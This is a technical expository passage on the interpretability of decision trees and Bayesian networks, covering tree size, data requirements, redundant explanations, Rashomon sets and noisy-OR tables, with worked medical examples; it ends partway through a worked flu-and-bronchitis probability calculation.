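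Every sign is relevant under all three rules, so the size of the tree depends not only on the number of relevant features but also on whether a few answers can settle the case. Counting rules are close to the worst kind for tree size. *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees* (Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu, 2023) cites a result implying that a single tree for "more than half" of $n$ signs needs at least on the order of $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ questions and leaves. The exact formula grows at the same rate. But 15 separate trees with one question each can apply the 15-sign rule by voting.

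The waste comes from keeping separate branches for cases that no longer differ in any way that matters. In the 15-sign tree, a patient with the first and third signs but not the second is on a different branch from a patient with the second and third but not the first, though both need six of the remaining twelve signs. If branches with the same counts could join, 64 questions would be enough instead of 12,869, because a path continues only while its counts of present and absent signs are each between zero and seven. The resulting diagram would no longer be a tree, and its reader would have to keep track of several routes to the same point.

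The tree for three signs out of five is already almost twice as large as the largest tree Piltaver and colleagues tested on people. A nurse could still use the 15-sign tree for one patient, since each path has only 8 to 15 questions. But an auditor would have to inspect 12,870 leaves and might not notice that the tree simply counts signs.

### What happens when the tree has to stay small?

A learned tree doesn't have to match the true rule exactly, but a small one doesn't come close. Suppose the 15 signs are independent and each is present in half of all patients. A tree that checks only five of them and goes with the majority has 20 leaves and classifies 71% of patients correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A tree that checks nine signs has 252 leaves and classifies 79% correctly. Under the depth limit of six that some researchers use, no tree for this rule could exceed 71%, because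 a sixth sign can't reverse the majority of the first five.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this problem in records of which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The researchers used language models to write principles that might explain the choices. For each pair of answers, a language model then judged which answer each principle favoured, or whether the principle didn't apply. The researchers compared several ways of combining these judgements to predict which answer people preferred.

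On new pairs, a majority vote among the principles was right 60.7% of the time and a decision tree 58.0%. After the researchers improved the principles, the vote was right 64.6% of the time and the tree 62.3%. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the trees were less accurate than the vote.

With the improved principles, the tree's predictions were closer to a priority rule, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, than to a majority vote. They matched the priority rule on 95.5% of pairs and the majority vote on 83.7%. A tree needs only 61 leaves to represent a priority rule for 30 principles, but would need about 155 million to represent an exact majority vote among 29, even if every principle always applied.

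Clifford and colleagues suggest that limits on size push learned trees towards priority rules. A small tree has room for only a few considerations, so it would look much the same even if people were weighing up many when they judge chatbots. It is therefore weak evidence that people rely on one or two overriding principles, though a reader could easily conclude that they do.

### The same questions in several places

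Trees also grow because the same questions have to appear on several branches. Suppose a patient gets one risk point for smoking and another for being over 60 with an abnormal blood test (an example adapted from Alex Freitas). As separate trees, the first rule needs one question and the second needs two.

A single tree that gives the total has to combine them. If it begins with smoking, smokers and non-smokers both still need the questions about age and the blood test, so the tree has five questions instead of three, and six leaves. Beginning with age or the blood test doesn't help, because the question about smoking then has to appear in several places.

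Tan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums*, use a function of the same form. They point out that when we add up independent parts, the numbers of leaves generally multiply:

$$\text{leaves}(f)\ \ge\ \prod_k \text{leaves}(f_k).$$

In the example, the parts have two and three leaves, so the combined tree has six. If ten yes-or-no features each add something to a score, the tree needs $2^{10}=1{,}024$ leaves to give every score exactly, while a linear model needs only ten weights and a starting value.

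Repetition also hides the simple structure. The reader has to compare the six-leaf tree's two branches to discover that age and the blood test work the same way for smokers and non-smokers. If an algorithm learned the tree from data, chance differences between the two groups could put the age cut-off at 60 for smokers and 64 for non-smokers, and the reader would have to decide whether that difference means anything.

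### Fewer cases behind each answer

The algorithm has to learn each copy of a question from a different part of the data. With 215 heart-attack patients, a tree with four leaves has an average of 54 patients per leaf, and a tree with 20 leaves has an average of 11. The 252-leaf tree for nine signs would have more leaves than patients.

Small leaves make the answers less reliable, since a few unusual patients can change an average of only 11 patients. Tan, Singh and colleagues add that a deeper tree is also more likely to include questions about irrelevant features. When only a handful of patients remain far down the tree, some irrelevant measurement will often separate them well by chance.

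The amount of data also limits how many features a path can use. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) observe in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* that if each question divides the cases fairly evenly, a tree's average depth can't be much more than the logarithm of the number of cases. Seven such questions divide 215 patients into groups that average fewer than two people. A million patients would allow about 20 questions. If 50 features are relevant to every patient, a typical path has to leave out most of them.

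A tree may therefore be small because there was too little data to grow it large enough to express the rule. A reader can't conclude from its size alone that the problem is simple.

### How much data does a tree need?

Additive functions, in which each feature makes a separate contribution, are among the easiest to describe. They are surprisingly hard to learn with a tree. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, proved a limit on how quickly the error can fall as the number of cases, $n$, increases. If $s$ features are relevant and each can take any value in a range, the expected squared error can't fall faster than

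$$n^{-2/(s+2)}.$$

The limit holds even if someone who already knows the true function chooses all the questions, so it doesn't come from the algorithm choosing poor questions.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose a tree has $L$ leaves and divides each relevant feature's range into equal intervals. There are $L^{1/s}$ intervals per feature, so each has a width of $L^{-1/s}$. The tree gives the same answer throughout a leaf although the true function varies there, and this causes a squared error of about $L^{-2/s}$. Adding leaves reduces that error, but it leaves only about $n/L$ cases in each leaf, so random noise in the averages adds an error of about $L/n$. The total is

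$$L^{-2/s}+\frac{L}{n}.$$

Up to a constant factor, the total is smallest when its two parts are equal, which happens at $L=n^{s/(s+2)}$. The error is then about $n^{-2/(s+2)}$. To show that no other division of the data does better, Tan, Agarwal and Yu worked out how large a leaf can be before the function varies too much inside it, and then how many leaves of that size are needed to cover the relevant region.

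The table converts the limit into sample sizes. The third column doesn't depend on the constants in the theorem. The last column ignores them, so it shows how fast the required sample size grows but doesn't predict the number for any real dataset.

| Relevant features | The error falls no faster than | Increase in data needed to halve the limit | Cases needed for $n^{-2/(s+2)}$ to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
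| 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times | 100 |
| 10 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times | 1 million |
| 20 | $n^{-1/11}$ | 2,048 times | 100 billion |

The best methods designed for additive functions need at most about 2.8 times as much data to halve the corresponding error rate, whether there are 2 relevant features or 20. Their advantage is that they can use all the cases to learn each feature's contribution. For example, a linear model uses every applicant to learn how much a year in the same job adds to a loan score. A tree bases its answer for each applicant only on the others in the same leaf, so it ignores most of the evidence about the effect of job length.

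By the same calculation, ignoring constants, the most accurate tree for a million cases would have about 1,000 leaves with 2 relevant features, 100,000 with 10, and 285,000 with 20. Even with two features the tree is large, because it approximates a smooth slope with many small steps. A readable tree with a dozen leaves would have a larger error, and more data wouldn't remove that error.

The theorem assumes that the true function is additive and that each relevant feature's contribution is a smooth curve that keeps rising or falling over at least part of its range. The data must include cases from that part, and the outcomes must contain some random noise. Each question in the tree must concern one feature, and each leaf must give the average outcome of its cases. The tree must also be "honest", with one set of cases used to choose the questions and another to calculate the averages. Most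 software uses the same cases for both.

The researchers ran simulations to see whether ordinary trees do any better, using 50 features, of which 10 or 20 were relevant. The error of honest trees fell at almost exactly the predicted rate. Ordinary trees had a higher error, which fell at a similar rate. Random forests, which average the answers of many different trees, improved noticeably faster, but still more slowly than the best methods for additive functions.

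When features are yes-or-no, there are no smooth slopes to approximate, so a tree with $2^s$ leaves can represent an additive function of $s$ features exactly. But with 20 relevant features, that is more than a million leaves.

### Why irrelevant features cost less

None of these numbers depends on how many irrelevant features the data contain. Irrelevant features make learning harder because some will match the outcome by chance, but the difficulty grows slowly as their number increases.

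Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, explain this by counting the possible trees. With $p$ available features and $n$ cases, there are at most $pn$ ways to choose the feature and cut-off for a new question, so there are at most $(pn)^L$ ways to divide the data into $L$ leaves. The extra error from having to choose among all of these grows with the logarithm of their number, and is roughly proportional to

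$$\frac{L\log(pn)}{n}.$$

The hospital's 981 useless laboratory readings multiply the number of possible questions by more than 50, but they raise its logarithm by only about half. A relevant feature that changes the answer at every leaf, as diabetes did in the earlier example, doubles $L$ and therefore the whole expression, so a single relevant feature can increase the expression more than 981 irrelevant ones.

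This argument assumes that the algorithm finds the best possible tree, which can take a very long time. Practical algorithms usually choose one question at a time. Klusowski (2021), in *Universal Consistency of Decision Trees in High Dimensions*, studied the most common of these, the procedure of Breiman and his colleagues known as CART. If the true function is additive, his bound on the error of a tree of depth $d$ is, up to a factor of two,

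$$\frac{V^2}{d+3}+C\,\frac{2^d\log(np)}{n}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $V$ measures how much the function goes up and down, summed over all its features. The first part shrinks as the tree gets deeper, and the second grows with the number of leaves. Since the number of available features appears only inside a logarithm, it can grow exponentially with the number of cases and the error still approaches zero, as long as $V$ stays bounded.

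But the error may approach zero very slowly. With a suitable depth, Klusowski's bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\log n$, so halving it requires squaring the number of cases, for example from a thousand to a million. He doesn't know whether CART is this slow or whether a better proof would give a faster rate. *Sparse learning with CART* (2020), his earlier paper, gives rates for more general functions under an additional assumption about the sizes of the groups. These rates again depend only on the logarithm of the number of available features, but the number of relevant features appears in the exponent, so adding relevant features weakens the bound much more than adding irrelevant ones.

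CART can fail completely when features matter only in combination. Suppose patients do badly if they have exactly one of two gene variants, and do well if they have both or neither. A tree needs only four leaves to express this. But if the variants are independent and each is present in half of the patients, knowing about only one of them doesn't help predict the outcome. CART scores each split on its own, so neither variant scores well. With a thousand other features available, it will probably split the data on irrelevant ones until few patients are left in each branch.

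Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian proved that, for rules like this one, the amount of data CART needs grows exponentially with the number of available features, while the amount needed for the best possible tree grows only logarithmically. Their theorem assumes yes-or-no features that are independent and evenly balanced. Real features rarely meet these conditions, and a variant with even a small effect of its own gives CART a signal to split on. But they also showed that the weaker this effect is, the more data CART needs.

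CART does much better when it can find the relevant features one by one. For instance, two features might each have an effect alone, while a third matters only in combination with them. The third becomes useful once the tree has split on the first two. For functions with this property, on the order of $2^s\log p$ cases are enough unless effects happen to cancel out, where $s$ is the number of relevant features and $p$ is the number available. Going from 10 relevant features to 20 multiplies this by 1,024, while going from a thousand available features to a million only doubles it.

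### When is a tree as good as any other method?

Xu and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about trees than Tan, Agarwal and Yu do, although Yan Shuo Tan is an author of both papers. They consider functions that behave differently in different regions. In each region, the answer depends on at most $s$ features, which may combine in any way. If the function is about as smooth as in the earlier theorem, the error of the best tree falls at roughly

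$$\left(\frac{\log(np)}{n}\right)^{2/(s+2)}.$$

They also proved that trees are optimal in the sense that, apart from the logarithm, no method can guarantee a faster rate for all functions of this type.

The exponent is the same as the one Tan, Agarwal and Yu found, so the two papers agree about how trees perform, but they compare trees with different things. When features can combine in any way, one part of the data may reveal little about another, and averaging nearby cases is about the best any method can do. In the special case of an additive function, each feature has the same effect everywhere, so distant cases are informative too. Other methods can use those distant cases, but a tree that averages within leaves can't. Klusowski's result is consistent with both papers, because an error can approach zero very slowly.

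People who know something about their problem can use this to judge whether a tree is suitable. A tree is a poor choice if 20 risk factors each add a little to every patient's risk. It may work well if different factors matter for different patients, because $s$ counts only the features relevant within a single region. In the heart-attack tree, for example, age matters only for patients whose blood pressure stayed above 91. If patients fall into 50 groups, each with its own two-feature rule, the tree still needs at least 50 leaves, but most of its paths can be short.

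## Does the path through a tree give the reason for its answer?

A short path through a tree can look like an explanation of the answer even when it includes a fact that counts against that answer. The heart-attack tree rates the 70-year-old woman as low risk after checking three facts: her blood pressure stayed above 91, she is older than 62.5, and she doesn't have tachycardia. Together these facts guarantee the rating, but her age is an odd reason for it, because being older than 62.5 can only raise a patient's risk rating in this tree.

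Her blood pressure and heartbeat are enough for the tree to rate her as low risk, whatever her age. If she were 50, the tree would give the same rating one question sooner.

A sufficient reason is a set of conditions that guarantees the answer whatever the values of the other features, and that no longer does so if we remove any one condition. "Blood pressure above 91 and no tachycardia" is a sufficient reason for the woman's rating. Her path is redundant because it contains a condition that isn't needed to guarantee that rating.

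### Checking a path for unnecessary conditions

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) give a simple way to find a sufficient reason. They remove one condition from the path and check whether any leaf with a different answer becomes reachable. If none does, they leave the condition out; otherwise they put it back. Then they try the next condition.

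The heart-attack tree has two high-risk leaves, one for low blood pressure and one for older patients with tachycardia. For the woman's path, the check goes as follows:

| Condition removed | Conditions that remain | High-risk leaf now reachable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure above 91 | over 62.5, no tachycardia | the one for low blood pressure | put it back |
| Over 62.5 | blood pressure above 91, no tachycardia | neither | leave it out |
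| No tachycardia | blood pressure above 91 | the one for older patients with tachycardia | put it back |

The blood pressure condition is unnecessary on the path for older patients with tachycardia, because low pressure would also put them at high risk. Two of the tree's four paths therefore contain an unnecessary condition. Izza and colleagues report the same count for this tree, which is the first figure in the 1984 book by Breiman and colleagues.

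A path can also leave out a reason. Suppose the man whose blood pressure fell to 85 is 70 years old and has tachycardia. The tree classifies him as high risk after one question, so his path includes only his blood pressure. But his age and tachycardia would be enough to classify him as high risk anyway. A doctor who looked only at the path might wrongly conclude that he would have been low risk with higher blood pressure.

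These guarantees are about the tree's answers, so they don't show that the woman's age is medically unimportant. The check also treats every combination of values as possible, so it may keep a condition that matters only for patients who could not exist, unless someone supplies the known constraints between features.

### How much longer than the reason can a path be?

Izza and colleagues proved that the gap can grow without limit as features are added, even in the smallest possible tree. Suppose a doctor should diagnose a disease if any one of $m$ signs is present. Every accurate tree without useless questions is a single chain, whatever the order of the signs. A patient who has only the last sign on the chain follows a path with $m$ conditions, even though that one sign is a sufficient reason for the diagnosis.

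This example may not be much of a problem, because a reader can see from the chain that every "yes" leads to the same diagnosis. Their earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), has a harder one. Suppose the signs come in pairs, and the doctor should diagnose the disease if both signs of any pair are present. With ten pairs, a patient might have only the first sign of each of the first nine pairs and both signs of the tenth. If the tree checks the pairs in order, this patient's path has 20 conditions, although the last two are enough for the diagnosis. Because the questions about later pairs recur on many branches, the tree has 2,047 leaves, and the simple rule is hard to see.

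A tree avoids redundancy only if every path is itself a sufficient reason. Izza and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely in practice, because few functions allow it. The parity rule is one that does, since every condition on every path is needed. But its tree doubles in size with each added feature, so a tree can be free of redundancy and still be unreadable.

### How common is redundancy in practice?

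Izza and colleagues checked trees they had trained on a range of public datasets and trees that others had published. They counted a path as redundant if it included at least one unnecessary feature.

| Trees | Share of paths that were redundant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the company Interpretable AI's software, maximum depth six | 32% on average |
| Trained with ITI, an older program | 47% on average |
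| 24 published examples, mostly from textbooks and surveys | 11% to 80% |
| Four published trees from algorithms that find optimal sparse trees | 55% to 75% |

The averages combine datasets with very different results. With Interpretable AI's software, 86% of the 22 paths in a tree about cars were redundant, but none of the 61 paths in a tree about handwritten digits were.

The optimal trees have the best possible trade-off between errors and number of leaves, but their paths can still contain redundant conditions. A tree applies its top question to every case, even if that question matters only for some of them. In one of the optimal trees, for tic-tac-toe positions, a path has five conditions: X holds the top-right and bottom-right corners, but not the centre or either left-hand corner. The two corners X holds are enough to determine the answer.

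In shallow trees, the share of unnecessary features on a path is usually modest. For the datasets that Izza and colleagues tabulate, the average share on a redundant path ranged from about a sixth to just under half in trees of depth six or less. It was much larger in deep trees. In an ITI tree for thyroid data, one path had 40 questions, but five or six features were enough to determine the answer, partly because ITI's trees often test the same feature more than once.

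### Can people find the reasons themselves?

A computer can find a sufficient reason quickly. It removes each feature on the path once and searches the tree after each removal, so the work grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. Removing the redundancy from an entire tree trained with Interpretable AI's software took an average of 0.06 seconds, compared with 70 seconds to train it.

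The check doesn't always find the shortest reason, because the result can depend on the order in which it removes conditions. One path with ten questions had 39 sufficient reasons, each with two to four features. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

This is harder for a person, because which conditions matter depends on leaves elsewhere in the tree. A doctor checking the woman's path has to compare it with only two high-risk leaves. In a tree with 64 leaves, 32 of them high risk, checking all six conditions on a low-risk path could take 192 comparisons.

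*No silver bullet* (2023), from the same group of researchers, argues that most people could not find an irreducible reason by inspecting a tree. It relies on worked examples such as the tic-tac-toe path and reports no results from human readers. In Piltaver and colleagues' animal study, people did fairly well on the related task of identifying what would change an animal's class, so some readers can probably find an irreducible reason in a very small tree.

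Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if that means having succinct explanations. The trees are still simulatable, since a nurse can follow a redundant path to the correct answer. But treating that path as a list of reasons can mislead people. If the test on a patient's age is redundant, for example, it is false to tell her that her age contributed to her low rating.

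Software can correct this, but it does so by producing a separate explanation, which models interpretable by design were supposed to make unnecessary. This explanation is at least reliable, because the computer can prove that it holds for the tree, while a saliency map comes with no such proof.

### Comparing models by the length of their reasons

If people want short reasons, we could judge models by the length of their reasons instead of their paths. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel do this in *Interpretable DNFs* (2025). A DNF (disjunctive normal form) is a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions. The heart-attack tree's high-risk rule is a DNF with two alternatives: "blood pressure of 91 or lower, or age over 62.5 with tachycardia". The low-risk rule, which also has two, is "blood pressure above 91 and no tachycardia, or blood pressure above 91 and age 62.5 or lower".

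Cooper and colleagues call a model interpretable if every answer it gives, positive or negative, has a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features, for some small $k$. The heart-attack rule meets this definition with $k=2$, although any tree for it must have a path with three questions. Among commonly used types of model, only trees with a small maximum depth always meet the definition. For linear models, random forests and neural networks, the number of features needed in a sufficient reason may grow in proportion to the total number of features.

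They also proved that if every answer has a reason with at most $k$ features, a DNF with at most $k^k$ alternatives can express all the positive answers, and another can express all the negative ones. This limit doesn't depend on the number of available features. It is 4 alternatives for $k=2$ and 27 for $k=3$, but 46,656 for $k=6$, so it guarantees a readable list only when reasons are very short.

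The reason for a tree's answer can be shorter than the path that leads to it. For example, if a tree diagnoses a disease when most of 15 signs are present, any eight present signs guarantee a diagnosis and any eight absent signs rule it out. Every answer therefore has a reason with eight features, although some paths have 15 questions. A patient could understand the reason for one diagnosis, but these short reasons don't make the whole tree, with its 12,870 leaves, any easier for an auditor to read.

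Cooper and colleagues propose nested DNFs instead of trees. A nested DNF arranges its conditions in a grid with $k$ rows and $k$ columns. Each alternative takes conditions from the left-hand end of one or more rows, up to $k$ in total. To explain a negative answer, we have to show that every alternative fails. We never need two failed conditions from the same row, because any alternative that includes the one further right also includes the other. Negative answers therefore also have reasons with at most $k$ features, since we need at most one from each row.

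They compared nested DNFs with CART trees of depth $k$ on 11 datasets. For each dataset they trained one DNF to describe the positive cases and another to describe the negative cases. With $k=2$, the better of the two DNFs was more accurate than the tree on seven datasets and less accurate on one. With $k=6$, the DNF and the tree were each more accurate on five. Picking the better DNF after seeing the test results biases the comparison in favor of the DNFs, and on some datasets the trees were still much more accurate. For banknotes with $k=6$, the tree was 99% accurate and the better DNF 90%. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether people find a nested DNF easier to use than a tree.

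### When a relevant feature is missing from the tree

Sufficient reasons leave out the unnecessary conditions on a path. A feature's absence from every path can also mislead a reader. The feature may be missing because another feature carries almost the same information, which is called masking.

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients and two blood tests, A and B, which give the same result for all but five of them. Used alone, test A misclassifies 20 patients and test B misclassifies 21, so an algorithm that minimizes mistakes will use A. Adding a question about B could then correct at most two mistakes, because B is right and A wrong for only two patients. If the algorithm adds a leaf only when doing so corrects more than two mistakes, it won't add the question. The finished tree leaves out B, and a reader might conclude that B is irrelevant, although it predicts the outcome almost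 as well as A.

The choice is also unstable. A is right and B is wrong for three patients. If two of them had gone to a different hospital, A would make 20 mistakes and B only 19, so the tree would use B instead. Such a change can also alter the rest of a larger tree, because the first question determines which patients the algorithm uses to choose each later question. Adding correlated features makes near-ties like this more likely.

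Breiman named this abundance of good but different models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose performance is within a chosen margin of the best. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, define the cost of a tree $T$ much as Breiman and his colleagues did, with a charge $\lambda$ for each leaf:

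$$C(T)=\text{share of cases misclassified}+\lambda\times(\text{number of leaves}).$$

If $T^*$ is the best tree up to some maximum depth, the Rashomon set contains every tree within that depth for which

$$C(T)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,C(T^*).$$

For the two blood tests, let $\lambda$ be 0.01 and let $\varepsilon$ be 5%. The table adds two trees that use the patient's age.

| Tree | Mistakes | Leaves | Cost |
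|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 20 | 2 | 0.120 |
| Test B | 21 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Test A, then age | 19 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Age | 40 | 2 | 0.220 |

If the first tree is the best, the limit is $1.05\times0.120=0.126$, so the first three trees belong to the set. The best tree doesn't use test B, but at least one other tree in the set does.

### Listing the trees that are almost as good

Arslan and colleagues note that a Rashomon set may contain more than a trillion trees, even with only ten features and a maximum depth of four. Their algorithm, SORTD, lists the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after the first hundred or the first million.

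SORTD can list trees from best to worst without first building every combination of parts, because a tree's score is the sum of the scores of its left and right parts. Lower scores are better. Suppose the two best left parts score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right parts score 0.10 and 0.32. The best tree combines the best part from each side, for a total of 0.20. The next tree must replace one of them with the second best from the same side, which gives either 0.42 or 0.50. SORTD lists the 0.42 tree and keeps the other for later. It was up to 100 times as fast as the previous method, but it accepts only yes-or-no features.

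Measurements such as age or blood pressure can have thousands of possible cut-offs. To keep the search manageable, researchers have usually allowed only a few per feature, such as three. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces an algorithm that can consider all of them, and saves time by ruling out similar cut-offs in groups. Suppose a tree's score is its number of mistakes plus a penalty for each leaf, and the limit is 75. If the best tree with a given cut-off scores 85, moving the cut-off past eight patients can lower the score by at most eight, to 77, so the algorithm can skip every cut-off within eight patients of the original.

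An exact search can still be slow. For a dataset with about 27,000 possible cut-offs, finding every tree of depth five or less within 3% of the best took 39 hours, while an approximate version took about five minutes. Across 20 datasets and three settings of the penalty per leaf, the average share of known trees that the approximate version found never fell below 94.5%.

Heile and colleagues also added cut-offs gradually on eight datasets to see what a search with few cut-offs misses. It missed many good trees, some features, and some cases on which good trees disagree. Most important features appeared early, but on some datasets new ones were still appearing late in the search.

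### What a user gains from the whole set

A user can choose a tree for reasons that weren't built into the algorithm. A cardiologist who distrusts any tree that ignores age could pick the third tree in the table, which makes one fewer mistake than the first and scores worse only because of its extra leaf. Arslan and colleagues searched the ten million best trees for ones that were also fair, meaning that they correctly identified positive cases at similar rates in two groups of people. Training a single tree for accuracy would not have revealed these options.

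The set also shows which answers depend on an arbitrary choice. The trees based on test A and test B give different answers for five patients, and their accuracy is too similar to tell which is right. A doctor might want to examine those five patients more closely, but couldn't identify them from the first tree alone, because their paths look as definite as any other patient's.

A larger set of trees can also give a more stable estimate of which features matter. Arslan and colleagues measured a feature's importance by how much worse the best trees scored when the algorithm couldn't use it. They then compared the results from smaller sets with a reference result from the 10,000 best trees. The top five features were similar in 19 of 29 datasets when they used only the best tree, and in 26 when they used the best 100. The full ranking matched closely in only 5 datasets with one tree and in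 17 with 100.

This measure doesn't fully solve masking. Removing test A raises the lowest cost only from 0.120 to 0.125, because test B takes its place, and removing B alone doesn't raise it at all, so both tests look unimportant. If we remove both, the best remaining tree in the table has a cost of 0.220. A user has to remove correlated features together, or check which ones replace each other across the set of trees, to discover that the hospital needs at least one of the tests.

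A feature's presence in a good tree doesn't prove that it is relevant either, because a tree can fall within the margin even if it uses a feature that matches the outcome only by chance. The Rashomon set also changes with the data, so Arslan and colleagues repeated their analysis on 20 random resamples of each dataset. A feature that stays important across the resamples is less likely to seem important only because of a few unusual patients.

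## Why do Bayesian networks become unwieldy as variables are added?

A new relevant feature can double the size of a decision tree, because the question about it may have to appear at every leaf. In a Bayesian network, the same feature adds only one variable, with a few arrows and a table. Networks can therefore include far more features than a readable tree, and some have over a thousand variables.

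As a Bayesian network gains variables, its drawing gets more crowded, its probability tables may get longer, and each answer may take more calculation. These three don't grow at the same rate, so a network can have a clear drawing and short tables and still give answers that nobody could check by hand.

### The drawing

A network with $n$ variables can have up to $n(n-1)/2$ arrows, which is 10 for five variables and 4,950 for 100. Most real networks have far fewer. For example, bnlearn, a software package for Bayesian networks, describes the ALARM network as a design for a patient-monitoring alarm system. ALARM has 37 variables and only 46 of 666 possible arrows.

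A drawing with few arrows per variable can still be too big to take in. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1994) describes a network of liver and bile duct diseases with 448 variables and 908 arrows. The researchers found existing software unsuitable for viewing or editing it, so they wrote a program that shows only part of the network at a time, such as one disease with everything that leads to it or follows from it.

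### How fast do the tables grow?

In the sprinkler network, "wet" has two parents, so its table has four rows. If a garden hose and a burst pipe could also wet the pavement, the table would need 16 rows. In general, the table for a two-valued variable with $k$ two-valued parents has $2^k$ rows, or 1,024 for 10 parents and 1,048,576 for 20. Adding variables that aren't its parents doesn't lengthen the table.

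The table also grows when variables have more values. Pradhan and colleagues give the general formula. A variable with $s$ values, whose parents have $s_1,\dots,s_k$ values, needs

$$(s-1)\times s_1\times s_2\times\dots\times s_k$$

numbers. With five parents and two values for every variable, that is 32. If each variable instead has four levels (absent, mild, moderate and severe), it is $3\times4^5=3{,}072$.

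Long tables are hard to estimate from data as well as hard to read. A million patient records would average less than one per row in the table for a variable with 20 parents. A large decision tree similarly divides its data among so many leaves that each may have too few records.

bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository* lists the size of many networks that researchers use to test their methods. The last column of this table divides the total by the number of variables.

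| Network | Variables | Arrows | Numbers in the tables | Numbers per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILDEW | 35 | 46 | 540,150 | 15,433 |
| ALARM | 37 | 46 | 509 | 14 |
| BARLEY | 48 | 84 | 114,005 | 2,375 |
| WIN95PTS | 76 | 112 | 574 | 8 |
| ANDES | 223 | 338 | 1,157 | 5 |
| MUNIN | 1,041 | 1,397 | 80,592 | 77 |

The number of variables in a network is a poor guide to the size of its tables. MILDEW and ALARM have the same number of arrows and almost the same number of variables, but MILDEW's tables contain over a thousand times as many numbers. MUNIN, a network for diagnosing neuromuscular diseases according to *BayesL* (2025), has 30 times as many variables as MILDEW but about a seventh as many numbers in its tables.

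The formula implies that a gap like the one between MILDEW and ALARM must come from variables with many values or many parents. Even with only three parents, a variable needs a table of $19\times20^3=152{,}000$ numbers if all four variables have 20 values.

At ten seconds per number, a person could read all of ALARM's tables in about an hour and a half, while MILDEW's would take 1,500 hours. A reader could see almost none of this difference in drawings of the two networks.

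### Shortening the tables with noisy-OR

A network's designers can avoid long tables by assuming a simple rule for how causes combine. The most common such rule is the noisy-OR, which Heckerman (2013, dating from 1989) explains in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* using diseases and the findings they cause. Each disease that is present has some probability of causing the finding by itself, and the finding appears if at least one of them causes it.

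Suppose flu causes a cough with probability 0.6 and bronchitis with probability 0.8. A patient with both diseases has no cough only if both fail to cause one, which has probability $0.4\times0.2=0.08$. Most versions also include a "leak", the probability that something outside the network causes the finding. With a leak of 0.05, the probability of no cough is $0.95\times0.08=0.076$, so the probability of a cough is 0.924.

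In symbols, if $q_i$ is the probability that disease $i$ causes the finding and $q_0$ is the leak, then

$$P(\text{no finding})=(1-q_0)\prod_{i\ \text{present}}(1-q_i).$$

A finding with $k$ possible causes now needs only $k+1$ numbers, or 21 instead of 1,048,576 for 20 causes. Each number also has a meaning that a doctor could understand, such as how often bronchitis alone causes a cough. Few doctors could estimate the probability of a cough given one particular combination of 20 diseases.

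The saving is possible because the noisy-OR becomes additive when we take logarithms. The product turns into a sum with one term for each disease present, so a reader can understand the rule in much the same way as a linear model.

The rule depends on two assumptions stated by Pradhan and colleagues. Each cause must be able to produce the effect without the others, and its probability of doing so must not depend on which other causes are present. An extra cause can therefore never make the effect less likely. A noisy-OR can't represent a medicine that suppresses a cough, two conditions that do harm only in combination, or the earlier rule about two gene variants.

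Other rules can cover some of these cases. *Towards an intelligent assessment system for evaluating the development of algorithmic thinking* (2025), a study in Swiss schools, uses noisy-OR to estimate pupils' skills from their answers, and also considers rules for tasks that require several skills at once. Pradhan and colleagues use a version called noisy-MAX for diseases with several levels of severity. But if causes interact irregularly, only the full table can describe the interaction.

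### A network with thousands of variables

In the 1980s, critics of probability theory said it was impractical for realistic expert systems. Heckerman and other researchers at Stanford responded by converting one of the largest medical expert systems, Quick Medical Reference, into a Bayesian network called QMR-DT. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013) reports that the experts who built the original system had spent more than 25 person-years on it.

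*Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max* (Takikawa and D'Ambrosio, 2013) describes a network with 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows, each running from a disease to a finding. A finding has about ten possible causes on average, but some have as many as 150. A full table for a finding with 150 parents would need about $1.4\times10^{45}$ rows, while noisy-OR needs 151 numbers.

The whole network needs 45,314 numbers: one for each arrow, a leak for each finding, and an initial probability for each disease. That is less than a tenth of the total for MILDEW, which has only 35 variables. Nobody could keep 45,314 numbers in mind, but a specialist could check them a few at a time by looking at the possible causes of one finding.

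Heckerman lists several ways in which the model departs from medicine. It treats every disease as present or absent, although many vary in severity. It assumes that diseases occur independently, but some diseases cause others. Some findings also cause diseases, as when a history of alcoholism leads to cirrhosis of the liver. Fixing these problems would mean adding arrows or values, which would make the network less simple.

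### Working out one answer by hand

The tables give the probability of a cough when we know which diseases a patient has. A doctor needs to reason in the other direction, from the cough to the diseases, which requires adding up the probabilities of every possible combination of values for the unobserved variables.

Suppose 10% of patients have flu and, independently, 5% have bronchitis. To find the probability that a patient with a cough has flu, we have to consider the cases with and without bronchitis, because we don't know whether the patient has it.

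| Flu | Bronchitis | Initial probability | Probability of a cough | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.005 | 0.924 | 0.00462 |
| yes | no | 0.095 | 0.62 | 0.05890 |
| no | yes | 0.045 | 0.81 | 0.03645 |
| no | no | 0.855 | 0.05 | 0.04275 |
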